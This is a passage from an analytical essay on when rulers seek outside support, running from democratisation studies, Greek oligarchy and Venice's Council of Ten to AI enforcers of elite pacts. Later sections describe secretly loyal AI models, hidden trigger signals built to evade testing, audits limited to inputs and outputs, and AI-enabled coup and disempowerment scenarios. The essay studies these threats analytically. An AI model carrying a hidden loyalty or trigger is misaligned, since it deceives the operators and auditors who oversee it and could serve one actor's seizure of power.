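Quarrels among insiders also contributed to many democratisations that Treisman did not count as partisan competition. In 12–22 per cent of episodes, a ruler needlessly alienated civilian allies or divided the ruling group, and outsiders won as a result. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor over more senior men in his party. They defected, and the opposition won the election. In 19–30 per cent of episodes, the ruler avoidably alienated the army or security services. Elite rivalry has therefore helped to widen political power in many more cases than the estimated 5 per cent in which an incumbent party widened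 it on purpose to win votes.

All of Treisman's episodes ended in democratisation, as he acknowledged, so they do not show how often a mistake or an appeal to outsiders leads to it. Many dictators have called a risky election and won it, or lost power to another dictator. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to see earlier decisions as mistakes. Treisman tried to guard against this by naming a feasible alternative for each mistake. He also found two or more mistakes in half of the episodes, so he could be wrong about quite a few mistakes without changing the overall result.

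### Unrest and revolutions abroad

Other researchers have studied changes in the right to vote, which are more numerous than democratisations. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data going back to the earliest representative institutions. The 348 extensions of the franchise in his data were more frequent after political unrest, and he concluded that the poorer classes had won the vote by fighting for it. He found little or no statistical support for the idea that rulers extended the vote to reduce patronage or to get men to fight. He left out contractions, such as the French law of 1850, so his results do not show how often politicians try to beat their rivals by shrinking the electorate.

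Unrest before a reform does not prove that fear of the crowd caused the reform. A bad harvest might lead to both, or a politician might encourage the unrest to put pressure on colleagues, as Salvestro de' Medici did. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tried to avoid this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. News of a revolution abroad can frighten a government and encourage its opponents, but the revolution is unlikely to result from a quarrel inside that government. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king could follow revolutions spreading across central Europe before he made his own concessions.

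Aidt and Jensen studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and based their main results on 16 major revolutionary events. One more event in Europe was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given year, one more revolution abroad would raise it to about 7 per cent. The result held after they allowed for income, education, war and other differences between countries. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

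This is good evidence that the threat of revolution mattered, but it doesn't show who used the threat or why. A revolution in Paris could frighten a whole cabinet in another capital, and it could also help the reformers in that cabinet defeat the conservatives.

Case studies give less support to the idea that fear of revolution widened the vote. In an unpublished 2012 paper, David Art examined 16 Western democratisations of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to Treisman, Art found significant evidence in only two cases that fear of revolution had prompted an extension of the vote, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Treisman's own results are similar. Although historians mentioned popular mobilisation in 75–84 per cent of his episodes, only 4–6 per cent fitted the full theory, in which rulers share power to make a lasting promise of redistribution.

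The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Aidt and Jensen only had to find that reform became more likely after revolutions, whereas Art and Treisman looked for signs that particular rulers acted for a particular reason. In almost half of Treisman's episodes with popular mobilisation, the protesters overthrew the rulers instead of making a deal with them. In more than a fifth, they were protesting about something other than redistribution, such as electoral fraud or a lost war. Some rulers may also have been afraid without writing it down.

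### Where votes already count

Partisan rivalry explains votes for women better than votes for poor men. Przeworski found that once parties represented the poorer classes, they treated women's suffrage as a way to do better in elections. Treisman's 5 per cent excludes women's suffrage because he thought it had different causes.

Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorted countries by how women gained the vote. In 15 per cent it came with a reform for all citizens, and in 28 per cent a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. In another 14 per cent the route was mixed, often after a return to democracy. In 44 per cent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argued that reform in these countries depended on politicians who faced competition and believed that women would support their party. Acemoglu and Robinson instead emphasised changing social values. The two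 explanations could work together, since a party that needs women's votes has a reason to embrace equality.

Partisan rivalry seems to do a lot to widen political power in countries where the losers of an election give up office, and little elsewhere.

A larger electorate does not always change who governs. Italy tripled its electorate in 1912 without changing its electoral rules or district boundaries. In *Enfranchisement and Representation*, Larcinese compared districts that gained many new voters with those that gained few. Where more people had gained the vote, left-wing reformers won a larger share of votes but no more seats, and the aristocracy and traditional elites kept theirs. In India, Cassan, Iyer and Mirza (2025) found that extending the right to vote in 1935 and 1950 brought only limited increases in participation. Researchers who count only who may vote will therefore overestimate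 how far power has spread.

### Dictators who found parties

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, studied how dictators who seize power by force use civilians against their armed rivals. A united officer corps can keep a bargain with the dictator, but senior officers in a divided army cannot guarantee that their subordinates will stay loyal, however much power the dictator shares. Plots with fewer than twenty men have sometimes succeeded, because the rest of the army tends to go along with a coup once it has begun.

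In Benin, several military governments tried to satisfy every faction in the army but still lost power. Major Mathieu Kérékou took power in a coup in 1972 and survived several attempts to overthrow him in his first two years. In 1974 he began to build a party led by six close friends. He gradually gave civilians a larger role in the main decisions, and their support helped him remove the officers he feared most. He stayed in control until 1990, when popular opposition forced him to accept democracy.

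Geddes and colleagues found that dictators were more likely to create a party when the group that had seized power was divided. Dictators who created one faced fewer coups and stayed in office longer, and their regimes outlasted otherwise similar ones without a party. Geddes's earlier paper, *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals*, also found fewer failed coup attempts. Some dictators in this position do not turn to civilians. Idi Amin ruled Uganda without a party after his coup in 1971. Democratic Audit's *What happens when a strongman dictator creates his own political party?* (2017) describes how he purged officers he distrusted and set up new paramilitary forces to offset the army.

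The party may not account for all of the longer survival. A dictator has to be fairly capable and last for some time before he can build a national organisation, and a dictator like that might have survived without one. Comparing otherwise similar regimes reduces this problem, but political skill is hard to measure.

These parties are probably the most common modern way for a ruler who fears his colleagues to court outsiders, and they give those outsiders very little power. Kérékou's civilians entered the ruling circle, but dictators choose such people because they are easier to manage than officers. The dictator may gain power over everyone in the circle even as it grows. Ordinary members get benefits that the ruler can take away. *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of the book containing the study by Geddes and colleagues, noted that most people stay loyal, or at least quiet, once their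 schooling, jobs and travel depend on the party.

Unarmed civilian supporters can protect a dictator, because officers prefer coups that nobody resists. Soldiers ordered to fire on fellow citizens may desert or mutiny. A Guatemalan officer said one coup failed because civilians stood in front of the tanks and the commander did not want to hurt them. When two senior officers publicly criticised General Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay over a treaty, his party organised letters to the newspapers and a large demonstration in the capital.

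This protection depends on soldiers who might refuse an order. Aidt and Jensen's model of franchise reform contains a similar condition. Rulers facing a likely revolution prefer extending the vote to repression only if

$$\sigma>\frac{L}{1-\delta},$$

where $\sigma$ is the cost of repression to each member of the elite, $L$ is what each would lose every year under democracy, and $\delta$ is again the weight people put on the future. With $\delta=0.9$, repression has to cost more than ten years of those losses before the elite prefers to share power. Every ruler in these studies depended on human police, soldiers and workers, so their record cannot show how often rulers would turn to outsiders if they needed none of them.

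## Can rulers stop one another from seeking outside support?

Competing for outsiders' support can leave every ruler worse off, so they all have a reason to agree not to seek it. But the weakest ruler, who gains most by recruiting alone, also has a reason to break it. The agreement therefore depends on the other rulers jointly punishing anyone who seeks outside support.

### How Greek oligarchs held together

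In *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, the historian Matthew Simonton (2017) argued that rich men in many Greek cities came to see democracy as a threat between the late sixth and mid-fifth centuries BC, and built similar oligarchic institutions to keep it out. In his view, democracy needed both discontented people and a renegade from the elite who would take up their cause, as Cleisthenes did at Athens. Oligarchs therefore had to stop one another from turning renegade and ensure that any renegade would find few followers.

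Rhodes (2017) listed the main devices in *Matthew Simonton*, a review of the book. Oligarchs voted in secret among themselves, so a member could oppose a powerful colleague without making an enemy of him, and the colleague could not check whether the members he had bribed or bullied had voted as he wanted. Where ordinary citizens had an assembly, oligarchs could use open voting there to pressure them.

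Sumptuary laws, which limit spending on things like feasts and funerals, made oligarchs live more alike. Without these laws, a very rich member could have dazzled the public and humiliated his colleagues. As Lee Trepanier explained in VoegelinView's *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, each oligarch considered his own qualities indispensable, so a slight to his honour could end in violence. The rulers enforced equality to keep the peace, not because they believed in it as a principle.

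They also appointed officials to settle quarrels early, away from the large juries that heard cases in democracies. A rich man pleading before hundreds of poorer men has a strong reason to tell them how badly his opponent treats people like them. Aristotle describes this problem at Heraclea, where oligarchs flattered the outsiders on their juries.

If a member of the ruling group still would not accept defeat, the others could unite to exile him. Exile separated him from potential followers, and anyone tempted to help him had to face the whole remaining group. But exile worked only while that group stayed united, and an exile could seek a foreign army's support or, like Cleisthenes, return when the people recalled him.

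Rewards for informers made it harder to plot in secret. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5 per cent chance of talking, independently of the others. A plot of five then has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot of fifty has only an 8 per cent chance. A ruler who recruits outsiders usually needs more people than one who conspires with two or three colleagues, so informers are a greater danger to him. Informers are no use against a ruler who appeals to outsiders in public.

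Finally, oligarchs brought some ambitious commoners into the ruling body and promoted men who had become rich enough to qualify. These men could rise by joining the regime, and the people lost leaders who might have organised them to support a renegade oligarch. An exclusion pact can therefore allow newcomers, as long as the rulers admit them together and no single ruler gets the credit.

Some of the methods that oligarchs used to keep the people divided could also undermine the pact among the oligarchs themselves. Individual oligarchs made countrymen their dependants, but an oligarch with many dependants had a private following he could use in a quarrel with his peers.

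These pacts broke down in several ways. Festivals and military campaigns brought the people together and let them see how weak their rulers were. A shock from outside could tempt one oligarch to make himself tyrant before the others reacted. When the rulers' institutions failed, one ruler might seek the people's support and lead an attack on the rest. When a pact broke down, the result could be one-man rule or wider participation.

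Rhodes thought Simonton's book valuable but doubted some of its evidence. Simonton sometimes took examples from tyrannies, or assumed that stories about early tyrants actually described later oligarchies. For instance, ancient writers reported that tyrants kept the people busy in the countryside, and Simonton argued that it was oligarchs who had done this. He also assumed that theorists' remarks, and democrats' statements about what they would never do, reflected what oligarchs did. Rhodes found game theory enlightening but warned that men who knew nothing of it often did by instinct what modern scholars can rationalise. So secret ballots and exile plausibly kept oligarchs together, but it is much less certain how many cities used them for that purpose or how well they worked.

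Simonton acknowledged that far less evidence survives for oligarchy than for democracy, though he thought earlier historians had not collected it properly. Anderson (2018), in a review also titled *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, noted that elites controlled large cities such as Corinth and Thebes for many years, but that "oligarchy" remained a term of abuse. Historians therefore have to decide for themselves which regimes to count as oligarchies.

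In *Sōphrōn Eunomia*, Simonton later wrote that he had been wrong to treat the oligarchs' public claims as empty. The oligarchs offered ordinary people consistent enforcement of the law and a disciplined army in return for staying out of office. A renegade would have had to offer more to win over people who valued these things. Simonton still thinks that oligarchs never made their rule widely acceptable, and democracy largely replaced it in the Hellenistic period, after Alexander the Great. But Alexander supported democracies in Asia Minor, so the decline of oligarchy does not prove that exclusion pacts always decay from within.

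### Venice and the Council of Ten

Venice kept its ruling class together for much longer. In 1297 it restricted its sovereign assembly, the Great Council, mainly to men who had sat in it during the previous four years, and later made membership hereditary. In 1310 the nobleman Baiamonte Tiepolo tried to overthrow the doge, the city's head of state. According to Ravegnani's biography *Il traditore di Venezia* (2017), Tiepolo had taken up the cause of the middle class that these rules excluded. The dominant nobles had pushed him and his father-in-law, Marco Querini, out of public life. Some historians think Tiepolo simply wanted to rule the city himself.

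An informer warned the doge, whose men defeated the rebels in Piazza San Marco. Tiepolo retreated to the market at Rialto, cut the bridge and held out until the doge offered him exile. The rebels who belonged to the Great Council were banished for four years. Badoero Badoer, a noble leader whom loyal forces had captured on his way to the city, was beheaded. Less than a month later, the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to punish the remaining plotters and prevent another attempt. The new council was supposed to be temporary but lasted until the republic fell in 1797.

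One faction could have used a council with such powers against its rivals, so ordinary members served for only a year and chose new heads every month. According to a summary of a University of Padua lecture, a state attorney also had to attend, warn the Ten if they were breaking their own rules and, if necessary, delay a decision until they had reconsidered it.

Marino Faliero had helped run the system. He joined the Ten at about thirty and served several times as one of its heads. In 1320 it chose him and a colleague to arrange Tiepolo's death, though Tiepolo survived until about 1328. Faliero became doge in 1354, and by the following April he was plotting with commoners against the nobility.

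Faliero, the doge, began with Bertuccio Isarello, a popular and fairly prosperous seaman who had just quarrelled with a nobleman. Isarello found twenty leaders, each of whom recruited forty men. Only five of the leaders knew that Faliero was involved. To stir up hatred of the nobles, some plotters went out at night, shouted obscenities about the wives and daughters of rich commoners, and called one another by noblemen's names. The plotters planned to ring the bells of San Marco, spread a rumour that a Genoese fleet was coming, and kill the nobles as they hurried to the palace. Faliero would then become lord of the city, and commoners would take over government posts.

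On the day set for the rising, a furrier named Vendrame lost his nerve and told a noble friend, Nicolò Lion, about the plot. The two went to the doge, Faliero, not knowing that he was behind it. Faliero said he had already investigated and found nothing. Lion insisted that the doge's councillors should hear the story, and Faliero gave way. Other informers soon came forward, and prisoners named him as a conspirator.

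The law required the doge to attend meetings of the Ten, but the councillors and the Ten met without him. They added twenty prominent nobles as advisers and excluded two officials who shared his surname. On 17 April 1355 they had him beheaded on the palace stairs, where he had sworn to respect the constitution. They also hanged eleven of his followers.

The trial records are lost. Chroniclers of the time thought Faliero wanted to make himself lord, and most modern historians agree. Giovanni Pillinini argued in 1968 that the winning faction had invented this charge. In his account, the nobility had split over the war with Genoa, and Faliero led the weaker side and relied on commoners who were his clients. In both accounts, Faliero sought help against his peers from people outside the ruling circle, but in Pillinini's he used them in a quarrel they did not understand.

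Another historian, Brunetti, called this the last serious attempt from inside Venice to overthrow the state by force. The Ten deserve only part of the credit, because they did not uncover Faliero's plot and did not yet exist when the plot of 1310 failed. It probably mattered more that Lion could bypass the doge with his information, and that the other nobles stayed united enough to act without the doge.

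### AI as a watcher and enforcer

Venice was lucky that a furrier panicked, but surveillance by AI could be far more reliable. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) asked whether an institution with AI that could match humans at every task could keep control for millions of years. One extreme measure they discussed was assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person constantly. They estimated that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, or less than $90,000 a year. They were thinking of a whole population, but at that price a dozen rulers could watch one another for about a million dollars a year, and none of them could then easily recruit eight hundred men unnoticed.

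AI might also make rulers' promises to one another enforceable. A strong ruler can promise today not to purge a weaker one, but the weaker ruler cannot count on that promise once the balance of power has shifted. Researchers on war call this a commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that people with different aims could build AI systems to represent a compromise among them, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The strong ruler then could not break his promise even if he later wanted to.

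Guaranteeing every ruler's place could do more than surveillance to sustain a pact against seeking outside support. A pact that only forbids appeals to outsiders protects the rulers who are winning, whereas adding the guarantee gives the weakest member much less reason to look for help.

An agreement that lasts indefinitely has to survive damage, changes of mind and new circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues proposed storing it in AI minds that understood its purpose and could apply it to new cases, and keeping copies of them in many places. Before an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies that had not had a chance to drift from their original aims. It could give each copy the evidence in a different order and let them compare their conclusions.

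They thought it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to. But they argued only that this was feasible, and assumed that people already knew how to give AI systems the goals they intended. Their argument about resisting rebels also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, which rival rulers do not have. Each ruler would have to hand over forces to the enforcer without knowing whether the others had kept some back.

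### Who controls the enforcer?

A ruler who helps to build the enforcer could try to make it secretly loyal to himself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. It reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with publicly available weights, and that these loyalties can evade audits that examine only inputs and outputs. It also describes a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These examples show that hidden loyalty is already a practical problem, though they are a long way from an army that secretly serves one ruler.

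Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a classification of secretly loyal AI systems, which range from those that respond to a fixed trigger with a fixed action to those that judge for themselves when and how to help their hidden master. The simple kind could be enough to destroy an exclusion pact. An enforcer that did nothing for one hour after receiving one ruler's signal might give that ruler time to arrest the others.

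Thorough testing might not reveal that signal. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible for a tester to produce. For example, a ruler could multiply two enormous prime numbers, publish only the result, and use the two primes as his signal. Nobody else could work out the primes in a reasonable time, though a computer could check them at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggested supervising a system whenever it receives such an unusual input, and examining its internal computations. The rulers would then have to trust the supervising systems too.

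In its earlier study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought also wrote that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to a model's internals and training data. A secretly loyal system can also pass its loyalty on to successors it helps to build. Each ruler would therefore need to inspect both the enforcer and the tools and systems that produced it. This is more realistic when the rulers have similar technical ability than when one of them runs the leading AI laboratory.

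A ruler who captured the enforcer would have little need for outsiders. The pact would end in personal rule, much as some Greek oligarchies ended when one member made himself tyrant. If the other rulers found out in time, they might stop trusting the machines and seek support from people or AI systems that their rival did not control.

The rulers could also disagree openly about whom the enforcer should obey. Forethought described military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. An enforcer would have a similar problem if two rulers accused each other of breaking the pact. If it could act only on a unanimous order, the guilty ruler could block it. If it obeyed a majority, three rulers could falsely accuse a fourth and use the enforcer to purge him. If it decided for itself, the rulers could no longer overrule it. Finnveden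 and colleagues proposed using several interpreters and settling their disagreements before anyone acted. That would protect against the failure of one interpreter, but the rulers would still have to agree on how to choose them.

No agreement can list every forbidden act. A rule against arming outsiders is fairly clear, but courting them is hard to distinguish from ordinary government. Perón built his following by running a labour department, where raising wages and settling strikes are routine work. Banning such work would make it hard to govern, but allowing it would let a patient ruler build up a constituency.

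When the Venetians tried Doge Faliero, they broke one of their own rules to save the others. A strict enforcer might have ruled that the Ten could not meet without the doge, which would have let Faliero block his trial by staying away. But if the enforcer were more flexible, a faction might have been able to exclude an innocent doge by calling the situation an emergency. Finnveden and colleagues thought that when AI interpreters could not agree, an institution could choose an imperfect but safe option and avoid the question in future. An institution that was very worried about drift could even halt technological change. Rival rulers would find it hard to agree on a safe option, because leaving things as they are helps whoever is ahead.

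### A ruler with nothing left to lose

Punishment deters only people who still have something to lose. Suppose a place in the ruling circle is worth one unit a year, and a ruler's colleagues have a chance $r$ of removing him in any later year, after which he gets nothing. He could appeal to outsiders now. With chance $p$ he would win and be safe for good, and otherwise he would lose everything at once. With $\delta$ again as the weight he puts on the future, staying quiet is worth $1/(1-\delta(1-r))$ and the appeal is worth $p/(1-\delta)$. He does better by appealing if

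$$r>\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The table gives the result for $\delta=0.9$.

| Chance that the appeal succeeds | Yearly risk of removal above which he appeals |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | He never appeals |

The ruler would also have to reward the outsiders, so in practice he would need somewhat better odds than these. Surveillance that cut his chance of success from 30 to 5 per cent would deter him as long as he expected to stay in office for at least this year. It would not deter a ruler who expected to be arrested tonight, because even a 1 per cent chance would be worth taking and a harsher penalty would make no difference to him.

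A removed ruler is less likely to fight if he has a safe way out. If he valued a comfortable exile as much as four years in power, he would prefer to fight only if his chance of success were above 40 per cent. The doge ended the fighting at Rialto by offering Tiepolo exile, but Tiepolo then spent years in contact with Venice's enemies. An AI enforcer might both guarantee an exile's safety and watch him, if he trusted it more than he trusted the colleagues who had removed him.

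A pact against seeking outside support is most likely to hold among rulers of similar strength who do not expect a purge and can all inspect whoever or whatever enforces it. Warnings have to reach all the rulers at once, because a report sent to only one may go to the ruler suspected of breaking the pact. The pact is at risk when one member is getting steadily stronger, when the group has already begun to expel members, or when outsiders have leaders and can act before surveillance is working.

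The most dangerous time may be before the enforcer is finished, because a ruler who expects to do badly under it knows that an appeal for outside support could succeed now but will be hopeless later. Finnveden and colleagues noted that an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more over time. This makes lasting control easier to begin but also gives a ruler who is falling behind more time to act.

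## Would humans be worth courting once AI does the work and the fighting?

A ruler who breaks an exclusion pact still needs outsiders who can help him. Cleisthenes had a crowd that could drive out a Spartan king, and Perón had workers who could stop the factories. If machines did the work and the fighting, the people might be able to do very little for a losing ruler who turned to them.

### How AI could loosen each tie

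Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence their government by voting and campaigning, and also by doing the work it needs to function. The second influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without that work. Even a democracy depends on most people voluntarily paying taxes and obeying the law, and a totalitarian state needs humans to run its secret police.

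A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings collects more when they are educated and productive, so it has a reason to provide schools and reliable courts even if it cares little about the citizens themselves. Kulveit and colleagues thought this incentive had helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after their autocratic rulers began investing in education. If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits they generated, and the government would gain much less from educating people.

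Automated forces would remove the restraint that comes from drawing soldiers and police from the population they control. AI could also weaken the threat of unrest by letting a state watch everyone closely enough to predict protests and break them up before they grow. A ruler losing to a rival would then have trouble mobilizing a crowd.

*Gradual Disempowerment* adds a less obvious tie, the legal system. People use their own judgement when they write, interpret and enforce laws. If AI systems took over this work, the law might become so complicated that citizens could not use it without an AI system's help. They might keep the vote but lose much of their ability to understand what the government was doing.

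A government could replace lost wages with payments from AI profits. But people would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer need their taxes. Anyone who sided with a losing ruler would risk that income.

No state has yet automated all these functions, so the argument rests on incentives, not direct evidence of how rulers would behave. Kulveit and colleagues mostly treated the state as a single actor. A split among its rulers could make people valuable again, but only if they could help one side.

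### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compared a country that gets most of its income from AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. They argued that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Oil weakens the first reason. AI could weaken both, because it could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs. The owners of AI would also have less reason than the owners of oil to develop the rest of the economy, since AI does not run out.

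But oil states differ a great deal. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explained the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

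*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's figures.

Drago and Laine doubted that people in an AI state could follow Oman's path. Such a state could spot nearly every serious threat and might use cheap autonomous drones to defeat an uprising. Even if its rulers gave in once, they could return to repression later. Norway looked more promising to them because it already had a stable democracy and a capable, largely honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. They also cited research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

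Norway's example suggests that people have to secure their share before the new income arrives. Irwin and colleagues similarly urged governments to tax AI before losing the incentive to look after their citizens. But the rulers discussed here are no longer constrained by such institutions.

Unlike an oil field, which stays valuable if its owner does nothing for a year, an AI company has to keep spending or a competitor will overtake it. This could keep rulers who depend on AI insecure and makes them more likely to keep quarrelling. But it does not make the public more useful to them, because a ruler who is falling behind needs chips and electricity first.

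### Strength that a ruler could buy elsewhere

If people could add almost no strength, a rival would gain almost nothing by courting them. In the worked example, a group with a strength of 1 received about 1 per cent of the prize.

A close contest could make such a group more valuable. Suppose the stronger side always wins, and the gap in strength between the rulers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A group with a strength of 1 could then change the result one time in twenty. The weaker ruler would also have to know the contest was this close.

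A ruler who needed more strength could also turn to machines. If a robot guard cost 10,000 dollars a year, no ruler, however desperate, would pay a human guard more for the same work. People would therefore be worth courting only for something that machines could not supply as cheaply.

People might still produce something worth having, even if machines produced far more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligent AI system that nobody can punish but that has to compete with others for what people produce. Such a system would take less from people if they could move to a competitor. Human rulers with AI might likewise take less from people who could move to another ruler's territory. But this would protect people only while their output was worth competing for, and a ruler could end the protection by closing the border.

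### Approval that somebody else respects

Popular approval can be valuable to a ruler if someone with real strength acts on it. Suppose rulers A and B have strengths of 60 and 40, and a foreign government with a strength of 30 will support whichever of them wins a fair vote. If B wins the vote, his side has 70 of the total strength of 130, and his chance of beating A is 54 per cent. If A wins it, B's chance is 31 per cent. Both rulers therefore have reason to court the voters, even though the voters have no force of their own.

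The foreign government has to care about the vote, which is most likely if it still answers to its own citizens. It also has to be willing to back the less convenient ruler. A could offer it chips or territory to ignore the result, or hold his own vote on terms he controlled, as Louis-Napoleon did. Officials at home could also make the vote matter by refusing to serve a ruler whom the public had rejected. A could prevent that by replacing them with obedient AI.

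The rulers might also respect a vote themselves, because it would let them settle a quarrel without destroying part of what they were fighting over. But almost any other method both rulers accepted would also do this, including a coin toss. In the past, elections also gave the losers some idea of how many people might resist them if they ignored the result. If voters could no longer resist, a ruler with more machines would have less reason to accept defeat.

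### Votes that AI systems obey

Military AI systems trained to follow the law instead of a leader could give voters a power they would otherwise lack.

Suppose 30 per cent of A's machines will obey whoever wins a lawful election. If B wins the election, 18 of A's 60 units of strength move to B, leaving A with 42 and B with 58. If those machines instead refuse to fight for either side, A has 42 against B's 40, and B has a 49 per cent chance of winning the fight. B would therefore want people's votes as much as a nineteenth-century party leader did, even if the voters were unarmed and unemployed.

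This works only if enough of the machines obey the law, they agree about which vote is lawful, and neither ruler has retrained them beforehand. A could try to shrink the electorate by lawful means, as the French Assembly did in 1850, or postpone the election by declaring an emergency. He could also secretly make the machines loyal to himself. Hadshar pointed out in *Extreme power concentration* that elections may have little influence if events move much faster than the electoral calendar.

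Votes could keep their value in this way even if people had become useless for everything else, so they are the best thing people might still offer. But somebody would have to build the safeguard before the rulers took over, or the rulers would have to want it themselves. If the rulers wanted machines just to enforce a pact among themselves, the machines could count only the rulers' votes.

### Access, sabotage and information

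People may keep doing physical work for some time after AI takes over most office work. *The Intelligence Curse* says this is possible but predicts that it will end as robots improve. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. If bargaining power followed wages, people in the remaining jobs might have their greatest influence partway through the change.

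A losing ruler could use a technician who could shut off the cooling in his rival's data centre, or a driver who knew where the rival slept. This would work only if such people worked close to something important and the ruler could reach them unnoticed. The rival could respond by replacing such workers with robots, watching them, paying them better, or spreading his equipment over more sites. Constant AI surveillance would also give rulers much of the information they once needed human informers to get.

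Even when it works, this kind of help is unlikely to bring many people into politics. If ten technicians can decide the contest, a ruler can pay them well and ignore everyone else. Sabotage by a large part of the population would be different, because a ruler could not easily buy off or replace everyone who lived near a power line. But these people would have to act together under surveillance, and they might destroy things their patron hoped to win.

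### Borrowed strength

A ruler could also make people stronger by giving them computing power or AI systems, but this does not automatically help him. If he has a strength of 40 and gives them 10, his side still has 40 in total, and he now has to please the people who hold a quarter of it.

B gains if the people can do more with the gift than he can. A could perhaps destroy B's data centres in a surprise attack, but not small systems scattered through a million homes. People may also own computers that B does not control. If he published one of his AI models, they could run it on those computers, which would add strength that neither ruler had before.

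A could confiscate the computers, cut off their electricity or publish a better model. B might also weaken the gift himself by keeping a way to switch the systems off. The people would then have only as much power as he allowed them, like the Red Guards, who depended on Mao's orders to the police. Without that control, they could turn the systems against him. An AI system that can design weapons is much riskier to hand out than a rifle, so a cautious ruler would probably share only weaker systems. Only a ruler close to defeat would have much reason to share stronger ones.

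### If generosity becomes cheap

People might live well even if they had nothing to offer. A ruler whose machines produced almost everything could make everyone rich while giving up very little. Much of the cruelty of past rulers came from wanting other people's labour or land, or from fear of losing power. A completely secure ruler with AI would have little need for other people's labour or land, and little to fear. Since most people care at least slightly about others, he might be generous.

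If output grew a hundredfold and the rulers gave away 1 per cent of it, the public would receive as much as the entire economy produces today. Even the tiny share that very weak outsiders get in the worked example could therefore make them rich.

But this argument is strongest for a single ruler who is safe. A ruler with rivals may think he needs every chip and power station to defend himself, so the rivalries that might lead him to court people could also make him less willing to be generous. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that abundance could protect people from much of the harm of inequality, but warns that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. It advises people to worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power.

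A generous payment does not give people a share in power, because the giver can stop it. Julius Caesar cut the number of people receiving free grain by more than half, and they could not stop him. A public with no vote would be better off rich than poor, but it still would not be a constituency. Gifts would also be a poor way to win people over if both rulers could afford them, since each could easily match the other's offer.

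### Manufactured support

A ruler who can produce public support with AI may not have to earn it. He could fill the internet with fake supporters, who might impress a foreign government but could not physically resist an army. He could also use AI to change what real people want.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, modelled rulers who need a majority for their policies and can pay to shift opinion. The cost rises more and more steeply with the number of people they have to persuade. A sole ruler who may want a different policy next year does best to keep the public divided. If 90 per cent support the current policy, he has to win over 40 per cent of the population to reverse it, but only 1 per cent if 51 per cent support it. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, he moves the public towards an even split more quickly.

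Two rulers with opposite aims who take turns in office face a different problem, because an evenly divided public is easy for the next ruler to win back. Each may therefore try to build a majority so large that his rival will not bother to overturn it, which Kunievsky called a "semi-lock". Suppose it costs $ax^2$ to change the minds of a share $x$ of the public, and getting the preferred policy is worth $H$. In the two-period version of the model, the rival will shift opinion by at most

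$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{H}{a}},$$

so a majority is safe from him if it is at least $\tfrac12+\Delta$. The table gives some examples for $H=1$.

| Cost of persuasion $a$ | Most the rival will shift | Majority that deters him |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points | 60% |
| 25 | 20 percentage points | 70% |
| 4 | 50 percentage points | 100% |
| 1 | Everyone, if necessary | None |

When persuasion is expensive, a ruler has reason to build a broad and lasting majority. But if it is very cheap, a rival can overturn any majority by changing the public's mind. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, both rulers respond by pushing the public towards an even split.

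A ruler has little reason to give people a lasting share in power if his rival can win them over next month. The cost in the model can include rewards for supporters as well as messages. If AI made messages much cheaper but not rewards, rulers would probably send more messages and give fewer rewards. People might do better if the two rulers' messages cancelled out, since a real benefit could then decide whom they supported.

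Kunievsky did not measure how persuasive AI is. His model also assumes that both rulers accept majority decisions, take turns in power and can persuade people equally easily. A losing ruler would probably have the weaker AI. If his rival also controlled the networks, he might be unable to reach the public at all, and even a sincere and generous offer would do him little good.

### Appeals to the public in 2026

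Two events in November 2026 test whether powerful people seek public support as AI advances, but the test is limited because both involved appeals to an electorate that still had power.

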